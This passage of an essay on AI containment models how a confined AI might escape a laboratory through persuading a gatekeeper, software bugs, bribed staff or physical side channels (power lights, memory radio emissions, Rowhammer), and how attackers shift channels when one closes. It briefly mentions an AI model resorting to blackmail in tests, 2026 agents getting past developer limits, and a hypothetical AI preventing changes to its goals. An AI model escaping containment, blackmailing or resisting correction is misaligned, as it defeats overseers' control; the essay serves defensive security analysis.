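If nobody could persuade the gatekeeper, 0.70 would become 1, and the total chance of a serious breach would fall to about 27%. That is a large improvement, but a system with that much risk is not safe by any ordinary standard.

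Her firmness also makes the other precautions more effective. Closing the software channel reduces the total by about 6 percentage points when she is persuadable and by about 8 when she isn't. A software fix makes no difference in any year when the AI would have talked its way out anyway, and a firm gatekeeper prevents those escapes.

Channels are independent if a breach of one doesn't change the probability of a breach of another. They are rarely quite independent, since one careless manager can weaken several at once, but we can still set limits on the total risk without assuming independence. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that when any one of several conditions is enough for a disaster, the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. It also can't be more likely than the sum of the conditions' probabilities. However the channels are connected, the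 total risk here must lie between 30% and 60%, and between 10% and 30% after the laboratory closes the conversation.

Correlated failures raise the risk when every layer of defence must fail before harm occurs, but lower it when the failure of any one channel is enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that chance is 10%, and nine of them add nothing. For ten alternative channels, each with the same 10% chance of failing, the total risk is about 65% if the failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. A laboratory that treats its channels as layers will therefore badly underestimate its risk.

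The calculation also assumes that the other four chances stay the same once the conversation is closed. An attacker who changes route could raise them.

### Why the inference appeals

The director can watch the gatekeeper win against the AI because their contest has two sides, a transcript and a result. But nobody notices when the display program handles every message properly for a day, and there may be no record at all of a technician who was never offered a bribe.

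A channel that nobody has attacked therefore looks much like one that can withstand attack. If no one has tried to exploit the display program, a year without incidents is equally likely whether or not the program has a serious bug, so such a year should not change the director's confidence in it.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this problem affects computer security in general. People can see that a system is insecure when it fails, but no observation shows that nothing bad will ever happen to it. He mentions that he had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That could mean the password was good enough, or only that nobody had tried very hard to guess it. Pavlovic and Seidel make the related point that all security claims have a lifetime. The gatekeeper's results might no longer hold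 once the laboratory installs a more persuasive model.

People can make the same mistake in the pessimistic direction, by concluding from a gatekeeper's loss that no form of containment can work. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that the AI's frequent wins in Yudkowsky's experiment may have helped convince people working on AI safety that containment was a dead end.

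### When firmness is good evidence

The director's case is strongest in a laboratory where conversation is the weakest channel. In the example above, a perfectly firm gatekeeper removes about 45% of the total risk, nearly four times as much as closing any other channel would. Her firmness helps even more when engineers have secured the other channels well. If each of the other four had only a 1% chance of a breach, her firmness would cut the total risk from about 33% to about 4%.

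Herley's argument is also a reason not to dismiss a firm gatekeeper just because nothing visible happens. Lifeboats make no difference to a ship's passengers unless it sinks. Similarly, a firm gatekeeper and a weak one will have the same results if the AI never tries to persuade them. Herley recommends stating when a precaution should make an observable difference. A gatekeeper's firmness should make one when a persuasive adversary is trying to obtain something that only she can give.

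We can also say exactly when her record supports the larger claim that the system is secure. Let q be the proportion of insecure systems whose weaknesses all lie outside the conversation. Let m be the chance that a gatekeeper whom the real AI could persuade would pass the tests anyway. Then

probability that an insecure system passes = q + (1 − q) × m

To move from 50% confidence to 95%, the director needs this probability to be no more than 1/19, or about 5%, so both q and m have to be small. If q is 3% and m is 2%, he just reaches 95%. If q is 80%, even a perfect test raises his confidence only to 56%.

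He can reduce m by improving the tests. The testers should be about as persuasive as the AI, use the methods it could use, and have as much time as it would. The laboratory should count every result, and repeat the tests when it changes the AI or gives the gatekeeper a different job.

If the director claims only that the AI won't talk her into connecting it, q is zero by definition, because no other weakness is relevant to that claim. Good tests of the gatekeeper are then enough to support it. With m at 2%, his confidence would rise from 50% to 98%.

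To show that the system is secure, he has to find q some other way, because conversations with her won't reveal it, however many there are. Somebody has to attack the display program, try to bribe the technicians, look for signals from the hardware, and check what the chemist has been making.

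## What attackers do when one channel is closed

The five-channel calculation assumed that closing the conversation would leave the other risks unchanged. That would be reasonable if breaches were accidents. But an adversary that had been spending its time on the gatekeeper can now spend it on the technicians or the display program.

Criminologists call it displacement when an attacker switches to another channel, target or method after defenders have made the first one harder. If the owner refuses to sell, the property developer can change his method and threaten her son's job, or target someone else, such as the brother who holds her power of attorney. He can wait a year and try again when she is short of money. He can also leave her alone and go after the house next door, so that her neighbour faces the same problem.

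Whether an attacker does any of this depends on what other methods would get him what he wants, what they would require, whether he knows about them, and how much time and money he has. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, part of a guide to analysing crime, lists similar factors: the offender's motivation, his familiarity with other places and methods, and nearby opportunities. A casual shoplifter probably won't travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, but someone who steals to pay for drugs is more likely to look for another target. Offenders who do move tend to stay near places they already know, such as the streets around their home or work, and to use methods they have used before.

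### An attacker with limited effort

A small model shows how these factors combine. Suppose that an attacker who spends e units of effort on a channel succeeds with probability

1 − exp(−a × e)

where a measures how weak the channel is. Each extra unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure, so success becomes more likely but never certain. Let a be 0.5 for conversation with the gatekeeper and 0.3 for the next best channel, the software. The AI has 2 units of effort to spend. All these numbers are invented.

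Each unit is more effective when spent on persuading the gatekeeper than on attacking the software, so the AI spends both units on her and succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%. If she becomes immune to persuasion, the AI spends both units on the software instead and succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−0.6), or about 45%. Testers who only talk to the gatekeeper would conclude that the risk had fallen from 63% to zero.

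The software's breach rate, meanwhile, goes from 0% to 45% without anyone changing a line of code, because the AI now attacks it.

The result depends heavily on the attacker:

| Attacker | Success before closing the conversation | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Has 0.5 units of effort | 22% | 14% |
| Has 2 units | 63% | 45% |
| Has 2 units, but needs 1 to learn about the software | 63% | 26% |
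| Has 2 units and knows of no other channel | 63% | 0% |
| Has 10 units | 99% | 95% |

The conversation-only test is accurate only for the attacker who knows no other way in. Closing the conversation channel makes hardly any difference to the attacker with 10 units.

Attackers may also give up before they run out of effort, because continuing isn't worth it. Suppose an attacker values success at three units of effort. The first bit of effort on the conversation returns 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 times the effort put in, so the attack is worth starting. The first bit on the software returns only 0.9 times the effort put in, so this attacker gives up when the conversation is closed. An attacker who values success at a hundred units of effort would start on the software at once.

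### Hijackers and metal detectors

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. In *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, Landes found that hijackings declined substantially between 1973 and 1976, when the authorities caught every hijacker. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero also found, in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), that new attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at the checkpoints.

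But Landes had counted only hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of several kinds of attack by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model let each kind of attack depend on the recent history of the others, so they could test whether a policy against one kind affected the rest. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations.

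Enders said in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that he and Sandler expected terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources much as firms do. They expected the groups to switch to similar kinds of attack when one kind began to take more resources.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database, gives pooled figures from a 2006 review of five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security led to about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. When the reviewers combined the two, they found no statistically significant effect.

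That looks like complete displacement, but the evidence isn't strong enough to establish it. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they were largely studying the same attacks. Other changes in the 1970s could also have affected terrorism. The combined effect may be a real benefit that was too small to reach statistical significance in these data. Enders and Sandler also found that some kinds of attack rise and fall together rather than replacing each other. Metal detectors, for example, reduced both hijackings and the attacks they classed as diplomatic incidents.

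### Card fraud

British banks introduced chip and PIN in the 2000s. Shoppers put their card in a reader and type a four-digit code instead of signing. This makes it much harder to use a stolen or copied card in a shop, but gives no protection when somebody types the card number into a website.

Most card fraud now involves remote purchases, where criminals use stolen card details to buy things online. Nasdaq Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* puts losses from this kind of fraud at £423.5 million in 2025, across 3.2 million cases. Losses on lost and stolen cards were £109.8 million, according to UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body. These figures are consistent with chip and PIN having moved fraud from shops to websites. But people also shop online far more than they did twenty years ago, which would have increased remote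 fraud anyway, and the 2025 figures alone can't separate the two causes.

The next defence, the one-time passcode, more clearly pushed criminals towards persuasion. Banks began to ask for a passcode, usually sent to the customer's phone, before approving a risky online payment. Which?, a British consumer organisation, writes that such checks "briefly deterred card fraudsters", but remote purchase fraud cases rose by 13% in 2025 to a record. Banks say that many customers are tricked into reading out their passcodes.

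Something similar may be happening in payment fraud as a whole. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes unauthorised fraud, in which the account holder doesn't approve the payment, from authorised fraud, in which criminals manipulate people into making the payment themselves. In 2025 banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, and losses from it fell by 5%. Total losses still rose by 4%, to £1.28 billion, so losses from authorised fraud must have risen. In a foreword to the report, two firms that sell fraud-detection tools, and so have a commercial interest in the subject, say that malware and remote access attacks have declined because criminals now exploit people's behaviour instead of technical flaws. None of this shows that the same criminals switched, but it fits the model, in which closing the software channel would make the gatekeeper a more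 attractive target.

Criminals also moved between scams that depend on persuasion. In 2025, losses to fake invoices and to fraudsters posing as chief executives, banks or the police fell to their lowest levels since comparable figures began in 2020, while losses to romance, investment and purchase scams rose to their highest. UK Finance partly credits better customer education for the falls. If so, the education reduced losses to the scams it covered but didn't stop losses to other kinds from rising.

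### Burglary and other everyday crime

For ordinary crime, displacement is less common than these examples suggest. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and surveillance. Many of the evaluations looked for displacement in several ways, for a total of more than 570 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime fell somewhere the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

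| What might change | Times examined | Displacement | Spillover benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the effects in 13 of the studies. When crime moved to another place, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction from the measure.

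In some cases, protecting one target has reduced crime there with no apparent rise elsewhere. After New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies there fell, with no sign that the robbers had moved to banks. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers who looked for increases in a range of other crimes found none. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, extra protection for some houses reduced burglaries across the whole estate.

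Spillovers happen largely because offenders misjudge what has changed. Clarke and Weisburd argue in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that offenders are unsure how far the increased risk extends and underestimate what they could still gain. A burglar on the Kirkholt estate may have heard that some houses had new locks without knowing which houses.

The percentages are rough. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the figures as a general guide. Evaluators may also miss displacement when offenders move to another police force's area or switch to a crime that people seldom report. Fewer than one in ten observations concern a change of method, the kind of displacement the gatekeeper's laboratory has most reason to worry about, while nearly half concern a move to another place.

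Still, the studies of everyday crime show that closing one channel doesn't always move the whole attack somewhere else, and the terrorism studies are equally strong evidence that attackers don't always give up. The difference probably depends largely on who the attackers are. Many thieves are opportunists who know a few methods and have other things to do, whereas a terrorist group has a continuing purpose and resources set aside for it.

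### An attacker that keeps searching

A capable AI could be further along this scale than any terrorist group. It wouldn't get bored or discouraged, and it might know as much about software as about people. It could also multiply its effort by running many copies of itself. In the model, that means it can put in a lot of effort and switch channels easily, so closing one channel would achieve little.

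Spillover benefits would probably shrink too, because a burglar who can check which houses have new locks has no reason to avoid the others. Confinement helps the defenders here, though, because the AI in the locked room may know very little about the technicians, the building or what the laboratory is monitoring.

Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to imagine an attacker who keeps working until they succeed. He says that people who invent a weak code picture an adversary who sees a string of random-looking symbols and gives up.

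Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* applies the same idea to an AI's goals. Suppose an AI searches for the best way to achieve a goal and settles on X, which its programmers don't want, so they add a penalty that rules out X. If the AI searches again with the same goal, it may well choose something very similar to X that just escapes the penalty.

His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for heroin. It then turns to cocaine. Once the programmers have penalised every known drug, it plans to invent a new one. Later it plans to build a machine to administer heroin, to pay people to administer it, and to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. The programmers block each plan, and the AI seems well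 behaved until it becomes capable enough to think of the next one. By the end it can prevent them from changing its goals, and it has noticed that it could alter people's brains directly.

These programmers change the AI's preferences, whereas a laboratory that closes a channel changes what the AI can do. In both cases, the AI keeps searching the remaining options. Displaced burglars also tend to stay close to where they started, but they do so because they know those places. The AI's next plan resembles its last one because a similar plan is likely to achieve the goal almost as well, and the AI could equally choose something quite different if that scored higher.

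According to Arbital, the problem arises under three conditions: the AI is searching for ways to achieve something, the situation is too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives to a blocked strategy, and people can't fully specify what they value. The second condition fails in noughts and crosses. If a player refuses to use the centre square, we can check that none of the other eight amounts to playing the centre. The third fails in chess, because a program's developers can define exactly what counts as winning and never have to patch that definition.

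A commenter on the page, identified only as Paul, accepts most of this but doubts how much it matters. He reads it as an argument against building AI by writing down a goal and adding penalties for whatever goes wrong. That method looks hopeless to him for many other reasons, so he expects sensible developers to work on designs that don't maximise an explicit goal. Yudkowsky replied that they might really disagree about whether advanced AIs will search for the best option across a complicated world. He expects they will, and that even a design meant to do only what people approve of would work this way once someone filled in the details.

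Another objection is that an AI trained on human writing may understand what a ban on heroin is for, and so see that cocaine is no better. Arbital's page argues that a set of labelled examples is unlikely to cover everything people care about, but an AI might still learn enough to avoid most of the steps in the story. This would help if the AI shared the purpose behind the ban, but a hostile AI could understand that purpose and still look for a way around the ban, as people do when they use loopholes in tax law.

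Paul's objection affects how much displacement a laboratory should expect. If its AI isn't pursuing any outcome beyond answering the current question, the AI may not look for another channel when one is closed. But the laboratory confined the AI because it couldn't be sure the AI had no further aim, and in 2026 some AI agents did look for another route when they met a barrier.

### When closing a channel is worth the cost

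If a breach would do 10 million dollars of harm, a firm gatekeeper that cuts the chance of one from 63% to 45% saves about 1.8 million dollars on average, so the laboratory should be willing to pay up to that amount for it. Against the attacker with 10 units of effort, the same gatekeeper saves only about 430,000 dollars, because the AI nearly always gets in through the software.

In the model, training the gatekeeper until she is as hard to attack as the software, with a at 0.3, lowers the AI's chance of success to 45%. Making her perfectly firm lowers it no further, because the AI can attack the software instead, so the rest of the training budget would be better spent on the software. If the laboratory also reduces a for the software to 0.1, and no other channel, including the gatekeeper, is weaker, the risk falls to about 18%.

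Securing both channels matters more than which one is secured first. If the laboratory had secured the software first and left the conversation at 0.5, the risk would have stayed at 63%, and its engineers might have concluded that their work was useless.

Closing a channel can also delay an attacker. The passcodes deterred card fraudsters only briefly, but a short delay may be enough for a laboratory that plans to replace the AI next month or uses the time to secure something else. Another option is to reduce the attacker's effort, perhaps by running the AI for much less time. In the model, cutting that effort from 10 units to 2 lowers the risk through the software from 95% to 45%, a far greater reduction than closing the conversation achieves against the same attacker.

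### When it does harm

If everything else stays the same, taking an option away can't increase an attacker's best chance of success or the worst-case loss, because the maximum over a smaller set of actions can't be higher. But closing a channel can still make people worse off, for example by changing what the defenders do. Suppose the laboratory trusts its firm gatekeeper so much that it stops reviewing the software, and a for the software rises from 0.3. At 0.5, her firmness no longer helps. At 0.6, the AI succeeds 70% of the time, more often than when she was persuadable, and the director's tests of her wouldn't detect the increase.

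An attacker may also switch to a method that serves it slightly less well but hurts other people more. That method was always available, but the attacker had preferred a milder one. Hostages often survive, so a measure that leads attackers to assassinate people instead of taking hostages could reduce the number of incidents and still increase deaths. NSF, the US science funding agency, reports that Sandler reached this conclusion about terrorists who bypassed well-protected facilities and attacked people instead. In the blackmail tests described earlier, an AI model likewise turned to a threat after judging that polite discussion was unlikely to work.

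Attacks can also move somewhere the defenders aren't looking. To include this in the model, let d be the rate at which an attack on a channel gets noticed and stopped. The chance of success becomes

a / (a + d) × (1 − exp(−(a + d) × e))

Suppose d is 0.5 for the conversation, which the gatekeeper reads in full, and 0.1 for the software, which few people examine. The AI has 2 units of effort and must stay with one channel. It succeeds 43% of the time through the conversation, and the laboratory catches it 43% of the time. If it uses the software instead, it succeeds 41% of the time, and the laboratory catches it only 14% of the time. Closing the conversation therefore reduces the risk of a breach by about 2 percentage points, but it also reduces the laboratory's chance of finding out that the AI is hostile by about 29 points.

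A firm gatekeeper doesn't have to drive an AI to another channel, because she can leave the conversation open. An AI that doesn't know how firm she is may keep trying to persuade her, and each attempt uses up its effort and gives her something to report. Her firmness helps the laboratory most while the AI still thinks she might give in. A capable AI will probably learn from her refusals that persuasion won't work, so the engineers should check the software before that happens.

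## Security mindset and ordinary caution when the attack surface cannot be listed

The engineers know to check the display program because it is on their list of channels, but they can't check a channel that nobody has thought of. Lampson doubted in 1973 that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a moderately complex system, so the laboratory needs a way to reason about the ones missing from its list.

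### Two ways to protect a password file

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Security Mindset* (2008) that good engineers think about how to make things work, whereas people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. He remembered opening a children's ant farm with a friend and finding a card to mail in for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card.

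Readers of Schneier's essay argued over whether this is fair to engineers, who also plan for failure. One of them, Pat Cahalan, pointed out that the engineer often gives the more useful advice, because accidents can be far more common than attacks.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides security skill into two parts. The first is imagining an attack and then blocking it, which many programmers can do. Coral, the security expert in the dialogue, calls this "ordinary paranoia"; this section calls it ordinary caution. The second, harder part is looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions.

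Her example is a file that contains every user's password. A cautious programmer imagines an adversary reading it, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. He might also encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. But the computer still has to decrypt the file whenever someone logs in, and an adversary might trick it into doing so.

Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a number that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. An adversary who reads the whole file still doesn't have a password to type in. The design no longer depends on keeping the file secret, but it does depend on the hash being hard to reverse and on users not choosing easily guessed passwords.

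Coral would also protect the file, as a second line of defence. She sees little value in hiding seven keys in seven places, because someone who has reached the encrypted file and the first key can probably read the disk directly and get the other six the same way.

Amber, the other character, thinks Coral's idea is only a cleverer version of the cautious programmer's. Coral concedes that the boundary may be fuzzy. But the cautious programmer can claim that the attacks he thought of will fail, while Coral can claim that reading the file won't help much, however the adversary managed to read it.

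### The isolated machine, written out twice

With ordinary caution, the gatekeeper's laboratory would list possible attacks and take a precaution against each. Someone with a security mindset would ask what assumptions each precaution still depends on, and whether a different design could remove them.

| Attack and precaution | Assumption that remains | Design that assumes less |
|---|---|---|
| The AI might use the wireless card, so engineers remove it. | No other part can send a signal that anyone receives. | Keep secrets off the machine, so that a signal has less to carry. |
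| The AI's output might exploit a bug in the display program, so programmers fix the bugs they find. | The AI can't reach any other bug. | Run the display on a separate computer that controls nothing else. |
| A technician might walk out with a disk, so guards search bags. | The guards find every disk. | Encrypt the disks with a key that the machine loses when the power goes off. |
| The AI might persuade the gatekeeper, so the director appoints someone firm. | She refuses every time. | Take away her power to connect the machine. |

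The designs on the right also depend on assumptions. For instance, the separate display needs a cable, and somebody has to check what can travel along it. The laboratory would also keep most of the precautions on the left, which are cheap and stop the most likely attacks.

Coral suggests that designers look for their assumptions by writing down the story of why the system is safe, using only neutral facts, though she isn't sure the exercise works. She would replace "Nobody can guess the password", which states a hope that the adversary fails, with two claims: that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, meaning it is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^50 possibilities, and that no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses.

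The second claim needs support, so she breaks it into three assumptions that readers can dispute separately. The system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so he can make at most 780 billion guesses. Since 2^50 is about 1.1 million billion, his chance of hitting one particular password is below 0.1%.

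"The machine can't communicate" is also a hope. An engineer could instead state how strong a signal reaches the corridor at the frequencies she has measured, and would then notice that she hadn't measured other frequencies.

The two approaches also treat small faults differently. If an unusually long answer crashes the display program, a cautious engineer may just restart it, since a crash doesn't let anything out. According to MIRI's dialogue, the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. A crash shows that the program doesn't work the way its developers believed, so they can't say what else it might do.

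### Channels that the description leaves out

Engineers list the possible attack channels by working from a description of the system, and every description leaves things out. A programmer describes memory as rows of cells that hold a one or a zero until a program changes them. A chip maker describes the same cells as tiny electrical charges packed close together. A radio engineer would notice that the wiring carries rapidly changing currents. All three descriptions are accurate, but a channel that is obvious in one can be missing from another.

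Security researchers have found several channels of this kind. *Video-Based Cryptanalysis* recovered a 378-bit secret key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers connected to the USB hub that was charging the phone. Designers had assumed that a power light shows only whether the power is on.

Rowhammer attacks broke the assumption that a program can change only the memory it writes to. Activity in some memory cells can disturb the charges in neighbouring cells. A programmer might therefore correctly prove that her program never writes to a protected area, yet the contents of that area could change while the program runs. Spectre undermined the seL4 proof in a similar way.

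*GSMem* reports that ordinary traffic between a computer's processor and its memory can produce radio signals at mobile phone frequencies. The laboratory was therefore wrong to assume, when it removed the wireless card, that a computer without a transmitter can't transmit.

These attacks needed favourable conditions. The phone had to keep using its key for about an hour, and the radio demonstration required a nearby phone that the researchers had already tampered with. An AI in a locked room may not know whether anyone is listening. So the experiments are good evidence that ordinary equipment has such channels, but much weaker evidence that a confined AI could use one.

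The missing detail can also be non-physical, such as who owns a domain name. MIRI's dialogue borrows an example from a security blog about companies that sent email from addresses ending in donotreply.com, expecting replies to go nowhere. None of them owned the domain. Somebody registered it and received the replies, along with bounced messages that included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company with a perfect diagram of its own computers would have missed this problem, because the domain wasn't part of them.

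The laboratory might try to estimate how many channels it has missed, using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two teams make separate lists, one with 20 channels and the other with 15, and 12 channels appear on both. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the channels, the total is 15/0.6, or 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing.

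But the estimate assumes that the two teams' oversights are unrelated. If both describe memory as ones and zeros, both will miss its radio emissions, and the estimate will be too low. A third team with the same training wouldn't correct this, although a radio engineer might.

### Options that nobody can conceive of

A more capable adversary makes possible attacks harder to list, because it may think of things that no team of people would. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the chessboard, but he can easily contain it in the wider world, where he knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board.

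Narrow domains give the weaker player more protection. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. But Arbital's page adds that this holds only while the machine is confined to playing. Every game runs on physical equipment, which a machine could use to act outside the game. In the page's example, the machine uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

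Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also describes a stronger form of the idea. An agent is strongly uncontainable if we don't know all the rules of the domain and might not recognise the agent's solution even if someone described it to us in advance. For example, a person in the eleventh century could follow every pipe on the blueprint for a modern air conditioner and still not see why it would cool a room, because he wouldn't know how gases behave under pressure. According to *Strong uncontainability*, no agent can have this property in every domain, since we know all the rules of noughts and crosses.

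The engineers' list of channels out of the laboratory can include only those somebody has thought of, and a much more capable AI might use one that nobody has. I think the argument is therefore right that checking every channel on the list doesn't show that the AI has no way out. It doesn't show that the AI has one either, because there may be no channels missing from the list.

We can sometimes rule out options without listing them. In chess, a player with only a king left can't checkmate anyone. This follows from the rules, so we don't have to check every possible game, and it holds for the best chess program as well as for a beginner. The engineers would like a few facts of this kind about the locked room.

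### Limits that bind any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for such facts in physics, information theory and the difficulty of computation. They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. AIvan grows steadily more capable, at first finding stored keys and eventually inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment so that radio signals can't get out, adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally using a one-time pad.

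A one-time pad is a string of random secret bits, as long as the message, that Alice and Bob share beforehand and use only once. Suppose the message is a single bit, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Alice and Bob have tossed a coin to get their secret bit. If it came up 1, Alice reverses the message before sending it, and if it came up 0 she leaves it alone. AIvan intercepts a 1. That could be a "yes" she left alone or a "no" she reversed, and the coin made these equally likely, so

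P(message | intercepted bit) = P(message)

AIvan knows no more about her answer than before. For a longer message, Alice does the same with a new secret bit for each bit. Being more intelligent wouldn't help AIvan, because the intercepted bits contain no information about the message's content. No method of codebreaking can work, including methods nobody can conceive of.

AIvan could still steal the pad, or read the message on Bob's desk. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that an AI probably won't break limits like this one, and is more likely to find an unforeseen way to violate an assumption about the limit or the system that relies on it.

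*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that people have already defeated many of the safeguards that the RAND report relies on. For example, the computer worm Stuxnet crossed air gaps, and anyone who can manipulate the staff can get past shielding or encryption. These examples are a good reason to distrust the safeguards, but they don't cast doubt on the physical limits. Stuxnet still needed a physical route, and it could reach isolated computers on storage devices that people plugged in. The essay gives a more hopeful assessment of RAND's suggestion that an AI should have to persuade several people instead of one.

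Limits on computation are harder to use than the one-time pad. The essayist Gwern describes an argument that intelligence can't grow without limit because some problems become too hard too quickly. A computer can sort almost any amount of data, but the work of finding the shortest route through a set of cities seems to grow explosively with the number of cities. *10 quick takes about AGI* replies that these results apply to methods that solve every instance of a problem. A particular instance may still be easy, and an AI attacking the laboratory has to get past only that laboratory's defenses.

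There may also be limits on how well anyone can predict people. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow until prediction fails, but leaves open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. If it is, an AI couldn't predict the gatekeeper's reactions in detail. That would make her somewhat safer to leave in the conversation, but it wouldn't protect the display program.

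A limit on how fast an AI can send data through one channel can rule out some attacks through that channel. Suppose engineers establish that the AI can send at most 1,000 bits a second through the screen. If the trained AI takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, copying it out that way would take about 250 years, so they can stop worrying about that attack through the screen. The same limit wouldn't prevent the AI from leaking a 128-bit key, which would take about an eighth of a second.

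The total rate at which data can leave the room is

total = screen + power light + memory's radio signals + …

and a limit on the first term tells us nothing about the rest. The engineers can do better by putting the limit on the walls instead. Whatever leaves the room has to cross them, so a good metal enclosure would weaken radio signals from every part of the machine, including parts nobody suspected. But the room also needs a power supply and a door, and the gatekeeper goes home every evening having read the AI's answers.

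### Whether the AI is an adversary

All this effort assumes that an adversary is looking for the gaps. Sceptics may grant that a hostile superintelligence would find a way around any list, but still ask why an AI would be hostile when its developers trained it to be useful and it didn't arrive from outside with its own plans. Some sceptics also want to see a demonstration first, because in computer security people earn credit by showing a break that works, and stories about possible breaks are easy to make up.

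In MIRI's dialogue, Coral answers that malice matters less than search, because a hard search can find weaknesses that accidents wouldn't. She adds that if an AI would harm its developers given enough power, they have built something that is in a sense trying to harm them. She would build a different AI that never runs such a search, rather than spend her time blocking the first one's routes to harm.

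That is closer to the sceptics' view than it first appears, because both sides want an AI that isn't an adversary. They disagree about how confident a developer can be of having one. The sceptics' question is a fair reply to anyone who says that every AI is an adversary, but the laboratory confined this one because it couldn't tell whether the AI was an adversary.

How much the laboratory pays for precautions should depend on how likely the AI is to be hostile. A precaution worth up to 4 million dollars against an AI that is certainly hostile is still worth up to 200,000 dollars when there is only a 5% chance that the AI is hostile.

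Sceptics who demand a demonstration confuse what to believe with what to do. A programmer with little time may reasonably leave some suspected security holes unfixed, but she has no reason to conclude they aren't there. The sceptics' complaint that nobody had shown a real case is also weaker now than it was a few years ago, because in 2026 AI agents got past limits their developers had set.

### Whether "think like an attacker" is usable advice

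In a 2008 blog post, *The Discipline of "Think Like an Attacker"*, Adam Shostack wrote that security experts had spent years telling people to think like attackers and that it hadn't helped. Designers tend to like their systems and look for reasons why attacks would fail, a problem he calls "creator-blindness". Telling them to imagine an attacker doesn't fix this, and most of them don't know what tools an attacker has. He compares the advice to telling writers to "find your mistakes", which is less useful than telling them to read their work aloud.

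Shostack teaches people to draw a diagram of their system and check each element against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), disclosure of information, denial of service, and gaining privileges one shouldn't have. If the engineers at the gatekeeper's laboratory asked about spoofing when they reached the director, they might notice that nobody could tell a forged order to connect the machine from a real one.

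I find Shostack convincing about teaching. Even Schneier thinks a security mindset is much harder to teach than a technical subject such as cryptography, and MIRI's dialogue acknowledges having no reliable method. But a checklist can't solve the problem of missing levels, because people apply it to the elements they drew. An engineer who drew the memory as one box among several might ask who could read its contents, and still not think of the box as a radio transmitter. The checklist makes the list of threats longer and less dependent on anyone's imagination, but it doesn't make the list complete.

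### What the laboratory can claim without a full list

Even without knowing all the channels, the laboratory can make the system's safety depend on fewer assumptions. If a safety argument needs twenty independent assumptions and each has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.98^20, or about 67%. With five such assumptions, it is about 90%. Fewer assumptions are not always better, since, as Coral remarks, two true assumptions are preferable to one false one.

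Simplicity also limits what a system can do. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel to the dialogue, explains that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the popular operating system Ubuntu does, because its developers couldn't review that much code with the same care. The laboratory would likewise have to give up some of what it wanted from the AI.

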